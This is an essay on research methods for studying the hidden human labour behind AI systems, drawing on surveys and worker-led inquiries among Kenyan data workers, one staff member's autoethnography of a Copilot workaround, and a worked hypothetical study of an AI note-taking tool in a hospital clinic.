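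There were only 81 replies, all from people the union could reach. Sixty-seven respondents were unemployed, which may have made them freer to talk but also more likely to have a grievance. Nearly all those who gave a location were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for the outsourcing company Sama. Only 21 of the 81 had labelled data; the rest were content moderators. Pidoux and colleagues don't claim the sample is representative. The replies are good evidence of conditions at Sama's Kenyan operation, but much weaker evidence about annotators elsewhere in Africa.

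### Data workers as researchers

The Data Workers' Inquiry goes further by letting workers choose the questions. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain its method in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. The method goes back to a 100-question survey that Karl Marx published for French workers in 1880. Between 2023 and 2025, the project involved 25 data workers from countries including Syria, Venezuela, Germany and Kenya. They received training in research methods, interviewed or surveyed their co-workers, and produced 21 works, among them reports, comics, podcasts and animated films.

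Workers can describe work that an outside researcher would struggle to discover. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who wrote one of the testimonies, annotated pornography by day. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that he then started a second job, sending sexual messages in real time as the human behind supposed AI companions. An algorithm chose which persona he adopted. His customers could hardly have described this work in an interview, because the product depended on their not knowing that a human was doing it.

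The project's organisers recruited only people who were involved to some degree in organising workers, partly because such people know how to handle the risks. The participants are therefore far from a cross-section of data workers, and workers who had no complaints, or were too frightened to join anything, are probably missing. The organisers also helped to structure and edit some of the works, and they worried that this would dilute the workers' own voices.

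Payment may have had an influence too. The project paid €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours, or €1,750 to €2,450 in total. That is at least three months' pay for most of the people in the African survey. Paying researchers properly is fair, but someone who earns that much from a project might hesitate to disappoint the people running it. Still, at least one participant openly defended free-market policies in a project with Marxist roots.

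The inquiries are strongest as evidence that particular things happen and of how workers understand them, but they are not designed to estimate how common those things are. The workers didn't even agree on what to call themselves, since moderators in Kenya saw themselves as tech workers while those in Germany insisted that they were data workers.

### One employee's script

Work inside an ordinary office can be just as hard to observe, especially when done in private. In *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), the first author, Shang Chieh Lee, studied his own attempt to make generative AI usable at a university. This method is called *autoethnography*. Lee analysed his field notes and old emails using an existing theory of how workarounds develop.

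The plan was to let staff without technical training ask Microsoft Copilot questions about a staff development fund. The fund's records would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, too many for the model to take in at once. Lee wrote a script that joined the records and summarised them in short reports for Copilot. A colleague who got a sensible answer from Copilot would have had no reason to suspect that the script existed.

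Lee considered the office politics harder than the programming. Colleagues worried about losing their jobs. A manager known for his technical expertise publicly questioned Lee's job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project must cost nothing and go through central approval. One obstacle delayed the project for months until a senior academic intervened. No system log would have recorded any of this, and an outside interviewer might have heard only that the project "took a while to get going".

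This is one participant's account of a dispute. Lee is careful to describe the managers' motives as he perceived them, but readers don't get the managers' version, and the senior leader may have had good reasons to control who handled staff records. Lee also doesn't report how many hours the work took. Newer AI systems can often write and run such a script themselves, so the technical part of the story may already be dated, though the political part probably still applies.

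### A protocol for a hospital

A small study can combine several of these methods. Suppose a hospital clinic buys a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctors' notes. The vendor advertises the tool as "notes that write themselves", and a researcher has two weeks to find out how much human work remains.

She begins with four separate interviews, because the clerk may not want to contradict the manager in front of him.

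- She asks the vendor who outside the hospital hears the recordings or reads the drafts, and what happens to the doctors' edits.
- She asks the manager which tasks have changed hands and which bills are new.
- A doctor opens the last note she signed and explains what she changed. She then estimates her editing time per shift and instructs a double for the next day.
- The clerk who prepares the billing shows her the last note that needed fixing.

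Next, the researcher observes two of the doctor's shifts, with the patients' consent. She chooses one ordinary weekday and one shift that the staff expect to be difficult, times the edits, and writes down anything the doctor or clerk does about the notes away from the screen. Only then does she look at the edit logs, so that they can't influence the doctor's estimate or her own observations. An average shift, with 20 notes, might look like this:

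| Evidence | Minutes per shift |
|---|---|
| Doctor's own estimate of her editing | 40 |
| Editing time according to the log | 70 |
| Logged time when the note was open but the doctor was doing something else | −15 |
| Doctor's repairs outside the tool, such as phoning the pharmacy about a wrong dose | +12 |
| Clerk's correction of billing codes, a new task | +30 |
| Total human work on the notes | 97 |

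If older logs show that the doctor used to spend 120 minutes a shift typing notes, her estimate implies a saving of 80 minutes. The measured net saving is only 23 minutes, because the doctor saves 53 and the clerk loses 30. The doctor has good reason to like the tool, and she may not know about the clerk's lost time.

Two shifts are too few to establish an average, but they are more useful for interpreting the logs. Of the 70 logged minutes, 55 were real editing, so the researcher could provisionally multiply a month's logged time by about 0.8 to estimate the time spent editing. She has no such record for the phone calls, so her estimate of the time they took remains a guess based on two days.

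The study misses people the vendor may have paid to transcribe and label recordings, and others it may still employ to check drafts. It also misses the night staff, the technicians who connected the tool to the hospital's records, the family doctors who receive the notes, and patients who later find a mistake and have to get it corrected. A report should list these groups even if the researcher can't say how much work each one does.

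If the hospital refuses both observation and access to the logs, four interviews can still support some claims. The researcher may report that the doctor and clerk described correcting notes, explain what they regarded as a serious error, and point out where their accounts differed from the manager's. She may not give a figure for the time saved or a rate of errors, and she can't conclude that nobody else was involved. Her statement of limitations could read:

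> We interviewed one vendor representative, one manager, one doctor and one clerk. We did not observe their work or examine edit logs, so we cannot estimate how often notes need correction or how much time the tool saves. The tool may also depend on people our participants did not know about or mention, including anyone who labels recordings or checks notes for the vendor.

### When being seen does harm

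The same study could hurt its participants. The clinic has only one billing clerk, so her manager could still recognise her in the report if her name were changed. He could also use the edit logs to compare doctors.

Lucy Suchman raised this problem in a 1995 article. According to AcaWiki's summary of it, *Making Work Visible*, scholars of work didn't seem to know much about how people actually do it. Suchman argued that any description of work serves somebody's purposes, so it matters who describes whose work and what they intend to do with the description. Other people's jobs tend to look simpler from a distance. A closer description can correct that impression and call into question who earns what, but the workers don't control how a manager will respond to it.

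Star and Strauss similarly warn in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that making work visible can give it legitimacy but also opens it to surveillance. Once a hospital has a list of each task its nurses do, it can credit them for comforting a frightened patient, or it can look for someone cheaper to do it. At the clinic, a manager who saw that editing took almost three minutes a note might set a target of two. Doctors could meet the target by reading less carefully, and the logged times would improve. The manager might also notice the clerk's 30 minutes and send the billing codes to a contractor.

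Data workers often take a risk by speaking at all. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 52 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work said they feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. Several of the union's spokespeople have been unable to find work in the industry, which Pidoux and colleagues attribute to blacklisting. The union's leaders also believe they lost their jobs because of their advocacy, and even the suspicion of retaliation gives workers a reason to stay silent.

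Participants in the Data Workers' Inquiry took different precautions. Three moderators in Germany who checked posts for Meta through the contractor Telus Digital wanted to name both companies in a podcast, despite their confidentiality agreements. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices, and spoke German because their accents in English might have given them away. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, published an animated film under her own name but didn't name the platforms she worked for. Local lawyers checked every work before publication.

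Research can also harm the people who do it. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator in Kenya, interviewed migrant women about violence and their dependence on work visas, and found it traumatic to revisit their stories. The organisers then hired a therapist for her and the other researchers. A university ethics form that covered only anonymity would not have addressed this harm.

### What workers gain

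Staying invisible also harms workers. A clerk whose corrections nobody records can't show that she deserves a raise, and a union can't bargain over unpaid hours it can't document. Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) describes a map by the student Cunyan Ma that links 13 labelling companies to 141 customers and to sites in 31 countries. Ma points out that data workers often don't know who their co-workers are, which makes forming a union nearly impossible. She hopes a later version of the map will help them find one another.

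Some workers have already organised. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to recruit members and help them tell their stories. Even at this public event, many speakers didn't give their full names, Koebler reports.

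The clearest benefits so far have been practical help and political attention. During her inquiry, Ranta learned that migrant data workers were stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs. She and the organisers set up a fund that paid for passports and tickets home for 11 women. Fuentes Anaya testified at the European Parliament, and one of the organisers read out the German moderators' demands there. The African map led to newspaper articles, but the union still can't register officially, so it can't get independent funding. Neither project reports that anyone's pay rose as a result.

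Who keeps the records affects who gets to see them. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024) describes how platform workers increasingly track their own work, and how researchers and advocates pool this data to hold platforms to account. The hospital clerk could also keep her own log of corrections and decide when to show it to her manager. If the researcher collects the log instead, she should first agree with the clerk on who may see it, and get the hospital's written promise not to use it to set targets or discipline staff. If the hospital refuses, the researcher may have to publish a less precise figure or leave out that part of the clerk's work.
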